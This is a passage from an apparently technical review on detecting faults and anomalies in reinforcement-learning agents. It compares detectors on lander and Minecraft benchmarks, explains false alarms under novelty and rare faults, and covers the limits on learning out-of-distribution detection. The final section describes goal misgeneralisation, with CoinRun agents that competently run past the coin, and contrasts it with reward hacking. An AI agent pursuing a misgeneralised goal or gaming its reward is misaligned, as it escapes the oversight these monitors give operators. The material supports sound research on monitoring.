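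Römer and colleagues then used the score to predict failures in two simulators and on a real robot, with thresholds set from 10 or 20 successful runs per task. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of failures and successes classified correctly, was 72%, eight percentage points above the best alternative. The score raised a false alarm in 19% of successful runs, compared with 42% and 46% for two detectors that measure how unfamiliar the observations are. Some of the real scenes contained new background objects, such as fruit, which probably caused some of the extra false alarms by making the images unfamiliar without changing what the policies would do. Disagreement between policies can therefore stay low in the face of some harmless novelty that a model of states would flag. But if the 72% and the 19% refer to the same runs, the score caught only about 63% of the failures.

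In the real-robot tests, increasing the ensemble from two policies to four raised balanced accuracy from 73% to 78%. It also raised the time the robot needed to compute an action from 1.5 to about 2.5 times that of a single policy.

*Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for extra copies. It estimates which other weights in the policy's last layer would fit the training data about as well, then calculates how much the action would vary across those weights. An earlier method, BayesDiff, took the same approach but reported far too little uncertainty. In a small test problem with 100 steps from noise to output, its variance estimate was 1/46 of the variance measured across 4,000 draws of the weights.

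The cause was that BayesDiff in effect treats the errors at different steps as independent. Suppose a policy takes $T$ steps of length $1/T$, and an error in its weights shifts the velocity by $e$. The same weights apply at every step, so the shifts add up to $e$ and contribute $e^2$ to the variance. If a new error is drawn at every step instead, the shifts mostly cancel, and their variance is $T \times (e/T)^2 = e^2/T$, which approaches zero as $T$ grows. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues correct this by tracking how the partly formed action depends on the weights. In their tests, the corrected method matched or outperformed several other estimators that work on a single pre-trained policy.

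### When every member makes the same mistake

Models with the same architecture and training data can agree confidently and all be wrong. Write each prediction as the true next state plus an error $b$ that all the models share and an error $e_m$ of its own:

$$\hat s^{(m)}_{t+1} = s_{t+1} + b + e_m$$

The variance depends only on the individual errors, because the shared error shifts every prediction and the average equally. If every door in the training mazes opened when the agent walked into it, five models might again predict movements of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 squares at a locked door. The agent doesn't move, so the average prediction is wrong by one square, but the disagreement is only 0.004. Using a hundred models trained on the same mazes probably wouldn't reveal the error either.

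*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on engineering simulations, adds that measuring disagreement does not explicitly compare new inputs with the training inputs. An ensemble detects unfamiliar inputs only if its members respond to them differently, and this needs checking for each application. Different starting weights and data orders are often enough to make the members differ, but *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) describes a simple case in which the differences collapse.

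Methods that reduce the computation an ensemble needs can also make its members less likely to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) examined an ensemble whose four members share most of their weights and differ only in how they scale each layer's inputs and outputs. After training on handwritten digits, the members gave almost identical answers even on unfamiliar images, while independently trained networks disagreed substantially. Sedlmeier and colleagues' ensemble has ten output layers that also share hidden layers. If the hidden layers turn a strange state into familiar features, all ten output layers receive the same misleading input. Similarly, a policy's last layer may receive only the information it needs to choose a movement, so Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues add a more direct encoding of the observation to that layer's input when they estimate uncertainty.

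According to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model tend to settle on similar solutions and lack the diversity that makes an ensemble useful. Römer and colleagues built their ensemble of two policies this way, and their results show that useful differences can remain. But both policies may inherit the same mistake from the original model, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

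The same applies to an agent's goal. Policies trained on mazes whose exit was always in the north-east corner may all learn to go north-east. If the exit were elsewhere, they would agree on the wrong corner and their disagreement score would stay low, unless somebody had trained them to disagree about the goal.

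## How well do the detectors perform in tests?

Most of the figures in the previous sections can't be compared directly because each team chose its own faults, environments and thresholds. The choice of faults can decide which detector ranks higher. For example, DEXTER's advantage over PEDM depends on scenarios that Nasvytis and colleagues designed to expose the weaknesses of existing detectors, and they themselves suggest using the two kinds of detector together. The lander benchmark OOD-RL-Bench makes comparison easier by testing eight detectors on the same runs and nine faults.

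### Nine faults in a moon lander

Mittag and colleagues used one trained policy to fly the lander in every run. They tested nine faults, with 20 runs per fault, and each fault began at step 166 of 500. For five of the faults, they let the lander fly normally and altered the log afterwards. For the other four, they interfered with the simulator during the flight, so the agent had to deal with the effects.

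The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. The false alarm rate is measured at 95% detection, and the delay at the detector's own threshold. A delay of 334 steps means that the detector raised no alarm before the run ended.

| Fault | Altered | Best detector | AUROC | False alarm rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on all readings | log | window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
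| Readings drop to zero at random | log | window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 1 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | log | window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| All readings shifted and more variable | log | density model | 0.997 | 1% | 0 |
| Readings up to 10 steps old | log | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Engine repeats an old command | flight | density model | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| All movements enlarged | flight | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
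| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | flight | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |
| Enlargement grows over 200 steps | flight | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |

Old readings are hard to detect because nearly everything in the log is true. The lander really was in each recorded state, and each state follows the one that really came before it. The only error is that each state is logged with an action from a later moment, and one engine burst usually changes the lander's motion very little.

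The main-engine fault is hard to detect partly because the benchmark labels every step after the onset as anomalous, even when the main engine is off and the simulator behaves normally. Suppose the engine fires on a quarter of these steps and a perfect detector reacts to exactly those. The other three quarters look like clean steps, so the AUROC is 0.25 + 0.75/2, or about 0.63. PEDM's 0.636 may therefore be less poor than it looks, although the lander's altered course could also raise the scores of later steps.

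Some of the good results depend on very large faults. PEDM's AUROC of 0.927 for enlarged movements comes from movements 2.2 times their normal size. It falls to 0.826 at 1.6 times and to 0.608 at 1.15 times.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a timely alarm either. PEDM has the best average AUROC of the eight detectors but also the longest average delay, at 272 steps. Its threshold is the highest score it gave to any held-back normal transition, and many faulty steps score above their clean counterparts without reaching that threshold. The detector based on window statistics does almost as well on enlarged movements (0.899) and raises the alarm after 27 steps. It's also the fastest on old readings, at 73 steps, but its AUROC there is 0.533, so many of those alarms are probably false alarms that happened to come after the onset.

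### Scores that rise without a fault

Because every faulty step in these runs comes late, a plain AUROC also rewards detectors whose scores simply rise with time.

Researchers already knew of a version of this problem in other kinds of time series. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) calls it run-to-failure bias. Many machines run until they break, so the anomalies in several popular datasets come near the end, and a program that always labels the last point as anomalous has an excellent chance of being right. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) suggests that the bias may be partly inherent in the task, since systems go from working to failing more often than the reverse. *PaAno* (2026) still criticises current practice for using benchmarks where anomalies occur only once or only at the end.

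Mittag and colleagues measured how much the detectors' scores drift during normal runs of the lander. They took fault-free runs and labelled everything after the usual fault onset as anomalous. A detector without drift should then have an AUROC of about 0.5. The Lyapunov detector, which measures how quickly a run separates from the most similar stretch of the recorded runs, had an AUROC of 0.812. Five others were between 0.64 and 0.68. The density model had 0.376, so its scores tend to fall during a normal run, which could hide a real fault.

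Their remedy, *matched-time evaluation* (described in the first section), compares steps from a faulty run with the same-numbered steps from a twin run that has the same policy and random seed but no fault. This lowered the Lyapunov detector's average AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54, close to guessing. PEDM's fell only from 0.935 to 0.874, so most of its apparent ability to detect faults was real.

The faulty run is compared with its twin at the same moment, even if the two landers are in different situations. For example, a fault may keep one lander in the air after its twin has touched down, so the comparison is between flying and standing still. Mittag and colleagues deliberately include these differences because the fault caused them, but a detector can then score well just by recognising the phase of the flight.

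### Fifteen detectors in six environments

One lander policy is a narrow basis for ranking detectors. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, by the same three researchers, tested fifteen detectors in six environments: the lander, a swinging two-link arm (Acrobot), three simulated running or walking robots, and a small version of Breakout. The researchers trained ten policies in each environment and treated each policy as one observation, since runs by the same policy behave similarly.

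The detector that the study introduces, ACTI, uses two models trained on clean runs: a forward model $q_f$, and a reverse model $q_r$ that works back from the next state to the current one, given the same action. ACTI takes the difference between their log-likelihoods:

$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

Some transitions are hard to predict in either direction, and the researchers hoped that the subtraction would cancel this shared difficulty. ACTI then measures how far $i_t$ lies from its usual value $\mu(t)$ at that step, in units of its usual spread $\sigma(t)$, and averages the result over the last 20 steps:

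$$z_t = \frac{|i_t - \mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}, \qquad S_t = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=0}^{19} z_{t-j}$$

ACTI had the best average AUROC. The table compares it with a version that ignores actions and with several detectors from the previous sections:

| Detector | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11 |
| ACTI without actions | 0.949 | 15.0% | 18 |
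| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 13 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27 |
| Autoencoder | 0.861 | 32.9% | 31 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53 |
| CUSUM | 0.740 | 50.5% | 183 |

The 12.8% is a rate per step, so a 500-step run with nothing wrong would have about 43 flagged steps in the last two thirds alone. The threshold used for that figure also depends on the scores of faulty steps, which an operator doesn't have in advance. With thresholds set from clean runs only, as they were for the delays in the table, nearly all the detectors flagged about 5% of normal steps, or 25 in a 500-step run.

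The reverse model was unnecessary. A control version with the same calibration and smoothing but only the forward model had an AUROC within 0.002 of ACTI's, a difference that was not statistically significant. The control version also raised the alarm about two steps sooner. The researchers had committed to this comparison before seeing any results, and they now recommend the simpler version.

Much of the gain came from processing the scores. At the middle level of fault severity, averaging the scores over 20 steps raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and delayed the alarm by about four steps. Using a separate normal value for each step, instead of one for the whole run, added 0.009 and made the alarm come 16 steps earlier. Including the action added 0.010 across all severities. Averaging alone added about as much as ACTI's entire lead over PEDM (0.041), though the two figures cover different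 ranges of severity. The study describes no such averaging for PEDM, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead would remain with it.

The average of 0.958 also covers only four types of fault. Before testing any detector, the researchers set the fault severities by measuring how much each fault changed the runs. They excluded a combination of fault and environment if, for example, a stronger setting had a weaker effect or the simulation became unstable. Of 54 combinations, 39 passed, and only noise, zeroed readings, shifted readings and stuck actuators passed in all six environments. Detection scores for these four faults had all been 0.919 or higher in the first lander benchmark.

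Old readings and the action-dependent fault each failed this screening in four environments. Where they passed, the results were mixed. The best AUROC for old readings was 0.733 in the lander and 0.720 in Breakout. For the action-dependent fault, it was 0.645 in Acrobot and 0.897 in Breakout. Faults that had looked easy to detect could also be harder when tested over more policies and severities. PEDM's AUROC for enlarged movements in the lander was 0.790, compared with 0.927 in the first benchmark. Choosing severities without looking at the detectors is a fair way to rank them, but here the resulting average leaves out most of the difficult cases.

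The timing artefact appeared again when the researchers labelled the late steps of clean runs as anomalous. Eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, "detected" a fault even though there was none. In an early trial with one policy and no clean twins, including the action seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09, about nine times the gain in the final study.

### A changed world or a changed agent?

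The fault does not change the agent's policy in any of these tests. For the five faults added to the lander's log, the agent's behaviour is also the same as in the clean run, because the altered readings never reached the agent. A high AUROC on these five faults shows that a detector can recognise a corrupted log.

The usual definitions of the task mostly leave out changes to the agent. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) call a transition out of distribution if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. The earlier benchmark by Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro also did not include changes to the agent.

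The stuck engine is the fault most like a change in the agent. The lander's log records the policy's command, so a transition model detects that the movement doesn't match it. If the log instead recorded what the engine did, the run would look like that of an agent that had started firing the wrong engine. Each burst would have its normal effect, so a transition model would have little to detect until the lander reached unfamiliar states. The density model that did best on this fault responds only to where the lander ends up, and Mittag and colleagues warn against treating its success as a diagnosis of the engine.

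The later study included a detector for cases where an agent enters unfamiliar combinations of state and action while the world still behaves predictably. Its AUROC was 0.862, and combining it with ACTI brought no improvement. This is weak evidence against the idea, because none of the four faults was designed to create that situation.

A few tests do change the agent, as Polynomaly does by comparing different policies. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) presents OPS-DeMo, a method for noticing when another agent stops following a known policy. If the known policy gives the observed action probability $p$, the error at that step is $1 - p$. While the agent follows the policy, the expected error is

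$$\sum_a p_a(1 - p_a) = 1 - \sum_a p_a^2$$

For the wall-follower at an opening on the left, the expected error under the known policy is about 0.06. Because the agent's behaviour after a switch is unknown, OPS-DeMo treats all actions as equally likely from then on, which gives an expected error of 0.75. These values are far enough apart that a few steps should be enough to distinguish them. If the known policy chose each of the four actions with probability 0.25, both values would be 0.75, and the error could not be used to detect a switch. The method also needs the known policy's probabilities in every state the agent reaches, so in a new environment it has the same weakness as any comparison with a reference policy.

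### One change at a time

In the benchmark runs, the fault is the only change to the rules, so an alarm about any change counts as correct. The tests therefore can't show whether a detector would stay silent if the lander were sent to a moon with different gravity that its policy could handle well. In 2022, Müller and colleagues named worlds that keep changing as a crucial area for future work, but neither benchmark covers them.

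*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) presents a monitor that predicts when a robot policy will fail and keeps learning after deployment. In simulation, it raised false alarms in 8–9% of successful runs on most groups of tasks. Under compound drift, when failures became much more frequent, the rate rose to 19–37%, even though the monitor could adapt.

Matched-time evaluation isn't available in an open-ended deployment either. It needs a clean twin, which is a second run of the same world from the same random seed without the fault, and only a simulator allows that. An operator has to set a threshold on the raw score, which includes any drift that a normal run produces. ACTI removes part of that drift by using a separate normal value for each step, because landings follow roughly the same timetable. This would help little in generated mazes, where the agent can be in a different situation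 at the same step of each run. BehaviorGuard's stored actions would fail there for the same reason.

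## Why do detectors raise false alarms in worlds that keep changing?

In a generated world, the level changes in every run, and a good agent copes with most of these changes. Many detectors score the new level together with the agent's behaviour.

### A new level changes the score

In a new layout, the start and world terms of a run's probability can fall even if the agent's policy has not changed. How much this affects a detector's score depends on what the detector models. If it models whole states, the score changes with any unfamiliar arrangement of walls. If it uses a forward model that has memorised thirty mazes, it can predict what lies behind each corner in those mazes but not in a new one.

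A high anomaly score in a changed world doesn't imply that the agent is doing badly. In *NovGrid*, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) built a tool that changes the rules of a gridworld partway through an experiment. They sort these changes by their effect on the length of the best solution. A *barrier* makes it longer, a *shortcut* makes it shorter, and a *delta* leaves it the same. One of their shortcuts moves the agent two squares per step instead of one, so the agent reaches the goal sooner if it can control the extra speed. One of their deltas changes which key opens a door. The best route stays the same length, but an agent that keeps trying the old key never gets through. A forward model trained before the change mispredicts steps in both worlds, even though the extra speed may help the agent and the key change stops it.

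Balloch and colleagues use "novelty" only for a sudden change in the environment's mechanics or properties. An outlier is an unusual point in an unchanged distribution. By this definition, a new maze from the same generator is at most an outlier, but a detector trained on too few mazes may still score it like a real novelty.

### Levels matter more than steps

How many mazes are enough? The best evidence comes from agents, not detectors. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on different numbers of generated mazes but gave each agent the same 256 million steps of practice. They then compared scores on the training mazes with scores on new ones:

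| Training mazes | Score on training mazes | Score on new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 8,000 | 98.5 | 83.3 |
| 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| 256,000 | 99.0 | 99.2 |

Every row used the same amount of practice, so the improvement on new mazes must come from the variety of levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues later tested agents on Procgen, a collection of sixteen kinds of generated game, and found that they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Agents need fewer levels in simpler worlds. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 are enough in MiniGrid tasks, which vary less than Procgen games.

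Detectors are also learned models and can overfit in the same way, though these figures don't transfer to them directly. A forward model that only has to learn how a step changes the agent's position might need few mazes, because the rule is the same in all of them, while a density model of everything in view probably needs many more. If a detector fits its training mazes better than other mazes, a threshold based on its training scores will be too low in the others.

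Holding back some of the data for calibration doesn't reveal this problem if the held-back steps come from the same mazes as the rest. The Procgen study found a similar problem in agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels. The agents became competent at the first several levels, which gave "an illusion of meaningful progress", but their performance on random sequences showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

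Steps from one level also resemble each other, so a large log can contain little independent information. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much. If each level supplies $m$ steps, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of two steps from the same level, then $N$ steps are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones for estimating an average score. Thirty runs of 500 steps give 15,000 steps. With a correlation of 0.2, they are worth only about 149. The same number of steps spread over 1,500 levels, ten from each, would be worth about 5,400.

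The number of calibration levels limits how well an operator can control false alarms. Suppose the threshold is the highest score from any of $n$ calibration levels, and the next level comes from the same generator. Each of the $n+1$ levels is equally likely to produce the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm in the next run is $1/(n+1)$. With thirty levels, this is about 3%, averaged over all the sets of thirty that the operator might have drawn. There is a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of drawing a set so unrepresentative that more than a tenth of future runs will raise a false alarm. Logging more steps from the same thirty levels helps little if the scores differ mainly between levels.

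All of this assumes that the generator stays the same.

### What a harmless shift costs

An illustrative calculation shows what happens when new levels raise the scores. Suppose that scores in familiar levels follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that faults raise the mean to 3.97. A threshold of 2.33 then gives 1% false alarms and catches 95% of the faults. The agent now moves to new levels, which it handles well but which raise the mean normal score to 1.5:

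| Situation | Threshold | Mean normal score | Mean fault score | False alarms | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar levels | 2.33 | 0 | 3.97 | 1% | 95% |
| New levels, old threshold | 2.33 | 1.5 | 3.97 | 20% | 95% |
| New levels, higher threshold | 3.83 | 1.5 | 3.97 | 1% | 56% |
| New levels also raise fault scores | 3.83 | 1.5 | 5.47 | 1% | 95% |

Raising the threshold by 1.5 restores the old false alarm rate, but it can also hide faults unless the effects of novelty and faults on the score add together. If the score is a sum of prediction errors, and the fault causes the same extra error everywhere, the last row applies. The operator then only has to recentre the scores, and faults remain as easy to detect as before.

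The third row applies when a fault keeps the agent away from the novelty. A car that stays parked on the on-ramp sees the same stretch of road at every step, while a working car drives on into unfamiliar traffic, so the new surroundings raise only the working car's score. Bounded scores can have the same effect, because novelty has already used up part of the range.

In the third row, the AUROC is still about 0.96, which would look good in a benchmark table, but the operator would have to either accept one false alarm in five or miss almost half the faults.

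Recentring is also harder when the shift differs between levels. Suppose the shift varies randomly across levels, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, and moves normal and faulty scores by the same amount. The overall standard deviation of normal scores is then $\sqrt{1 + 1.5^2}$, or about 1.8. At the old threshold, the false alarm rate is almost 10%. Raising the threshold to 4.19 restores the 1% rate but catches only 45% of faults. Subtracting one constant doesn't help, because the average shift is already zero. The detector would have to subtract each level's own shift, which it can't estimate from an agent that may be faulty.

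The false alarms would also be concentrated in certain levels. In a level with a shift of +1.5, 20% of normal scores exceed the old threshold, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 in a level with a shift of −1.5. So the average false alarm rate can look tolerable even though the detector is useless in some levels. CUSUM doesn't solve this, because it accumulates harmless shifts too.

### When faults are rare

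Even a low false alarm rate produces mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of runs with a fault, $d$ the share of faulty runs that the detector catches, and $f$ the false alarm rate per run. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs are faulty and the detector catches 95% of them, or 9.5 on average. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the 9,990 sound runs produce about 100 false alarms, so roughly 9% of alarms are real. At a rate of 20%, they produce about 2,000 false alarms, so only about 0.5% of alarms are real and an operator would investigate around 200 alarms for every fault found.

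This is the *base-rate fallacy*, the mistake of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. The problem is well known in computer security. Axelsson argues in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector's performance. In an earlier version (1999), Axelsson puts the required rate at about 1 in 100,000, under assumptions described as reasonable, and warns that this may be unattainable.

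The right false alarm rate for an agent depends on how often it fails. In the example with ten faulty runs, a rate of about 1 in 1,000 would make half of the alarms real, if the detector still caught 95% of the faults. But a stricter threshold catches fewer faults. With the bell curves above, a rate of 1 in 100,000 requires a threshold of 4.26, which catches only about 38% of them.

Novelty also increases the false alarm rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. A harmless shift of 1.5 makes false alarms 20 times as frequent at a threshold of 2.33, but almost 300 times as frequent at 4.26, where the rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 350. A detector designed for rare faults therefore depends most on new levels resembling the old ones.

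### False alarms in a Minecraft world

Most of the false alarm rates in the detector studies were measured in the training environment. Zollicoffer and colleagues' world model flagged the unfamiliar far side of a door, and they leave open whether such a view should count as novel. The answer depends on whether "normal" means everything the environment allows or only what the agent has experienced.

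Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *NovelCraft*, tested detectors on episodes that each began in a different environment. In a modified version of Minecraft, an agent has to gather wood and rubber and build a pogo stick, which takes about 60 actions. Some episodes contain something new, such as a jukebox, a fence or an unfamiliar kind of tree. The image detectors learned from more than 130,000 normal frames, and the researchers tuned them using five kinds of novel object that did not appear in the final test.

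The table shows the results for single frames, weighted so that novel frames make up 25% of the total. The third column gives the share of normal frames that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of novel frames. The last column gives the share of novel frames the detector catches when its threshold is high enough to make 80% of alarms correct.

| Detector | AUROC | Normal frames flagged | Novel frames caught |
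|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from known classes (NDCC) | 0.745 | 91% | 2.6% |
| Classifier confidence (ODIN) | 0.705 | 100% | 0.1% |
| Ensemble of five classifiers | 0.554 | 100% | 2.9% |
| Boundary around normal data (one-class SVM) | 0.584 | 90% | 0% |
| Autoencoder | 0.689 | 78% | 2.7% |

None of these detectors is usable at either setting. AUROC is also a poor way to rank them for an operator who wants few false alarms, because the ensemble has the lowest AUROC but catches the most novel frames at 80% precision. The detectors do poorly in part because the new object is often small, partly hidden or at the edge of the frame.

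Even the correct detections in this test would mostly be false alarms if the goal were to monitor the agent's behaviour. Nearly all the new objects neither help nor hinder the agent, which doesn't use the images and builds its pogo stick as before. Feeney and colleagues count them as novelties because they want agents to update their model of the world. They distinguish novelties, which require such an update, from outliers, which are rare events the model already allows for. Detecting a new object such as a jukebox doesn't help an operator judge whether the agent has gone wrong.

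A second test used only changes that affect the game, such as fences around the trees or a thief who hinders the player, and scored whole episodes. The best detector combined images with a log of positions and materials, and its AUROC was 0.85. At one setting, it caught 75% of changed episodes and flagged 22% of normal ones, and 95% of its alarms were correct. That share was so high only because about 85% of the test episodes contained a change, as the published rates imply. If only 1 in 1,000 episodes did, about 0.3% of its alarms would be correct.

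These tests cover novelty detection rather than faulty agents, so they don't measure how often a behavioural detector would flag a properly working agent in a new level. The robot tests by Römer and colleagues come closer, since some of their scenes contained harmless new objects.

### What open-endedness means for a frozen detector

More levels can solve the calibration problem if they all come from one fixed generator. In an open-ended world, they can't. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a formal definition that makes the difference precise. A system produces a sequence of items, and an observer learns to predict them. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error on item $T$ after learning from the first $t$ items. The system is *novel* to the observer if

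$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words, if the observer stops learning at any point, then for every later item there is an even later one with a larger expected error. The system is *learnable* if a longer history always reduces the expected error:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

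An open-ended system is both novel and learnable to an observer. A television that shows random noise isn't novel in this sense, because once the observer has learned that the picture is noise, nothing about it becomes less predictable. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't learnable, since earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

In monitoring, each item is one normal run in a new level, the observer is a detector, and the error is the detector's anomaly score. A fixed maze generator is not open-ended, however many mazes it can produce. If the generator draws each maze independently and the agent doesn't change, a frozen detector has the same expected score on every future maze. Its false alarm rate may be high, but it is constant, and the operator can measure it by sampling more mazes.

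In an open-ended world, a frozen detector has no such constant. Some later normal run will always have a higher expected score than any normal run so far. False alarms may still stay tolerable, because expected scores could keep rising but remain below a limit. Suppose the $k$-th new level has a mean score of $2 - 1/k$, with the same spread of 1 as before. At a threshold of 2.33, the false alarm rate starts at 9% and climbs towards 37%. At a threshold of 5, it stays below 0.2%. If the mean instead rises by 0.01 per level without limit, half of all normal runs exceed 2.33 by level 233, and every higher threshold eventually fails too. The definition allows both cases, and calibration runs from the early levels can't show which one applies.

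Whether a world is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues let the observer choose the error measure, and that choice determines which features matter. The same world can therefore be open-ended for a detector that looks for unfamiliar images but not for one that only predicts the effects of single steps. A detector that ignores more features raises fewer false alarms, but it also has less evidence of faults.

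Open-endedness can run out as well. One of their examples is AdA, an agent that trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, so they call it finitely open-ended with a horizon of roughly one month. If the novelty in a deployed agent's world levels off like this, an operator could calibrate a detector afterwards, provided the deployment lasts that long.

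### Why continued learning doesn't settle it

Because an open-ended world is learnable, a detector that keeps learning should predict each new level better than a frozen detector would. This reduces false alarms, but the detector can also learn to predict a persistent fault, such as a car that always parks on the ramp, and stop flagging it.

Suppose a detector has recorded 100 normal runs with a mean score of 0, and it flags any new run that scores more than 2.33 above the average of all runs so far. If 71 harmless runs with a mean of 1.5 follow, the average rises to about 0.62, and the false alarm rate falls from 20% to 7%. If 71 faulty runs with a mean of 3.97 follow instead, the average rises to 1.65, and detection falls from 95% to about 50%. Updating the average faster would remove the false alarms sooner, but it would also leave less time to catch the fault.

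If a detector learns only from runs that raised no alarm, it excludes much of the harmless novelty it needs to learn, while slow drift still enters its baseline. Someone has to judge which new runs are acceptable, because that can't be determined from the detector's scores alone.

Limited memory can also cause false alarms. Hughes and colleagues describe a person reading increasingly complex encyclopedia articles. Once the reader's memory is full and earlier articles fade, having read more articles no longer makes the next one easier to predict. Similarly, a detector that retrains only on recent runs could forget dry mazes during a long period of flooded ones, then raise false alarms when the agent returns to dry ones.

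### When detection is learnable at all

There are limits to how far a better algorithm could avoid these difficulties. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies detectors that train only on normal data. It defines detection as learnable if one algorithm, given enough normal data, can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable error for every combination of normal and anomalous data under consideration. Without restrictions on those combinations, no algorithm can do this, except in trivial cases.

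One obstacle is that normal and faulty behaviour can overlap. The wall-follower sometimes goes right at an opening on the left even when it is working properly, and a faulty agent makes the same move more often. Whether the detector should flag the move depends on how common faults are and how often they produce it, and the detector can't learn either from normal data. Fang and colleagues prove that detection isn't learnable in such cases if the detector's possible rules include one that accepts all the normal data and another that rejects all the anomalies.

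Even without overlap, detection with fully connected neural networks is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Meeting that condition may not help much in practice, because a finite number can still be very large. In the 2018 generalisation study, the agent saw a patch of the maze measuring 9 by 9 squares. If each square is either wall or open space, there are up to 2⁸¹ patches, or about 2 × 10²⁴, although the maze generator would rule out many of them. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, extends the impossibility results to the AUROC, so they don't depend on the choice of a threshold. It concludes that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

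Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They confirm that a lack of overlap between normal and anomalous data is not enough to make detection learnable, even under a weaker definition of learnability that lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. But detection becomes learnable if anomalies always lie more than some known distance $\tau$ from all normal data. Their general procedure then reduces to accepting a state only if it lies within $\tau$ of a recorded normal state. This rule never accepts an anomaly, so all its errors are false alarms, which become rarer as the recorded states fill the normal region.

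Filling the normal region can take an enormous amount of data. If each sensor reading ranges from 0 to 1 and the records have to be about 0.1 apart, two readings require about 100 recorded states and eight require about 100 million. Garov and Chaudhuri show that one fixed amount of data is enough in every case if the normal region has a known maximum size. In an open-ended world, the region keeps growing, so it has no known maximum size.

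These theorems also define an anomaly as any departure from the normal distribution, so a detector that is perfect by that definition would raise an alarm in the first flooded maze. An operator could instead define "normal" as everything a sound agent might do in any acceptable world, and "anomalous" as faults only. The recorded runs would then cover only part of the normal distribution, whereas the theorems assume they are a random sample of all of it. The minimum distance also becomes doubtful, because a faulty run in a familiar maze can lie much closer to the recorded runs than a sound run in a flooded one.

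## Why do detectors miss an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal?

Goal misgeneralisation is hard to detect because the agent may behave almost exactly as it did in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that stayed skilful in altered game levels but went to the wrong place. The paper distinguishes the *intended objective*, the reward used in training, from the *behavioural objective*, the reward the agent's behaviour appears to maximise. In training, both objectives led to much the same actions.

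This differs from reward hacking. The car that parked on the on-ramp scored well on a badly chosen reward. In the experiments below, the reward was correct, but the agents scored poorly on it once the levels changed.

### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a Procgen game, the agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the run. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach. The agents still crossed the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end.

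Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found the same result in *Goal Misgeneralization*, using a different training algorithm and a pool of almost 100 million training levels. Over 1,000 test runs, their agent scored nearly the same when they made the coin invisible, so it probably collected coins only by running into them. But in the experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin seems to have influenced it somewhat.

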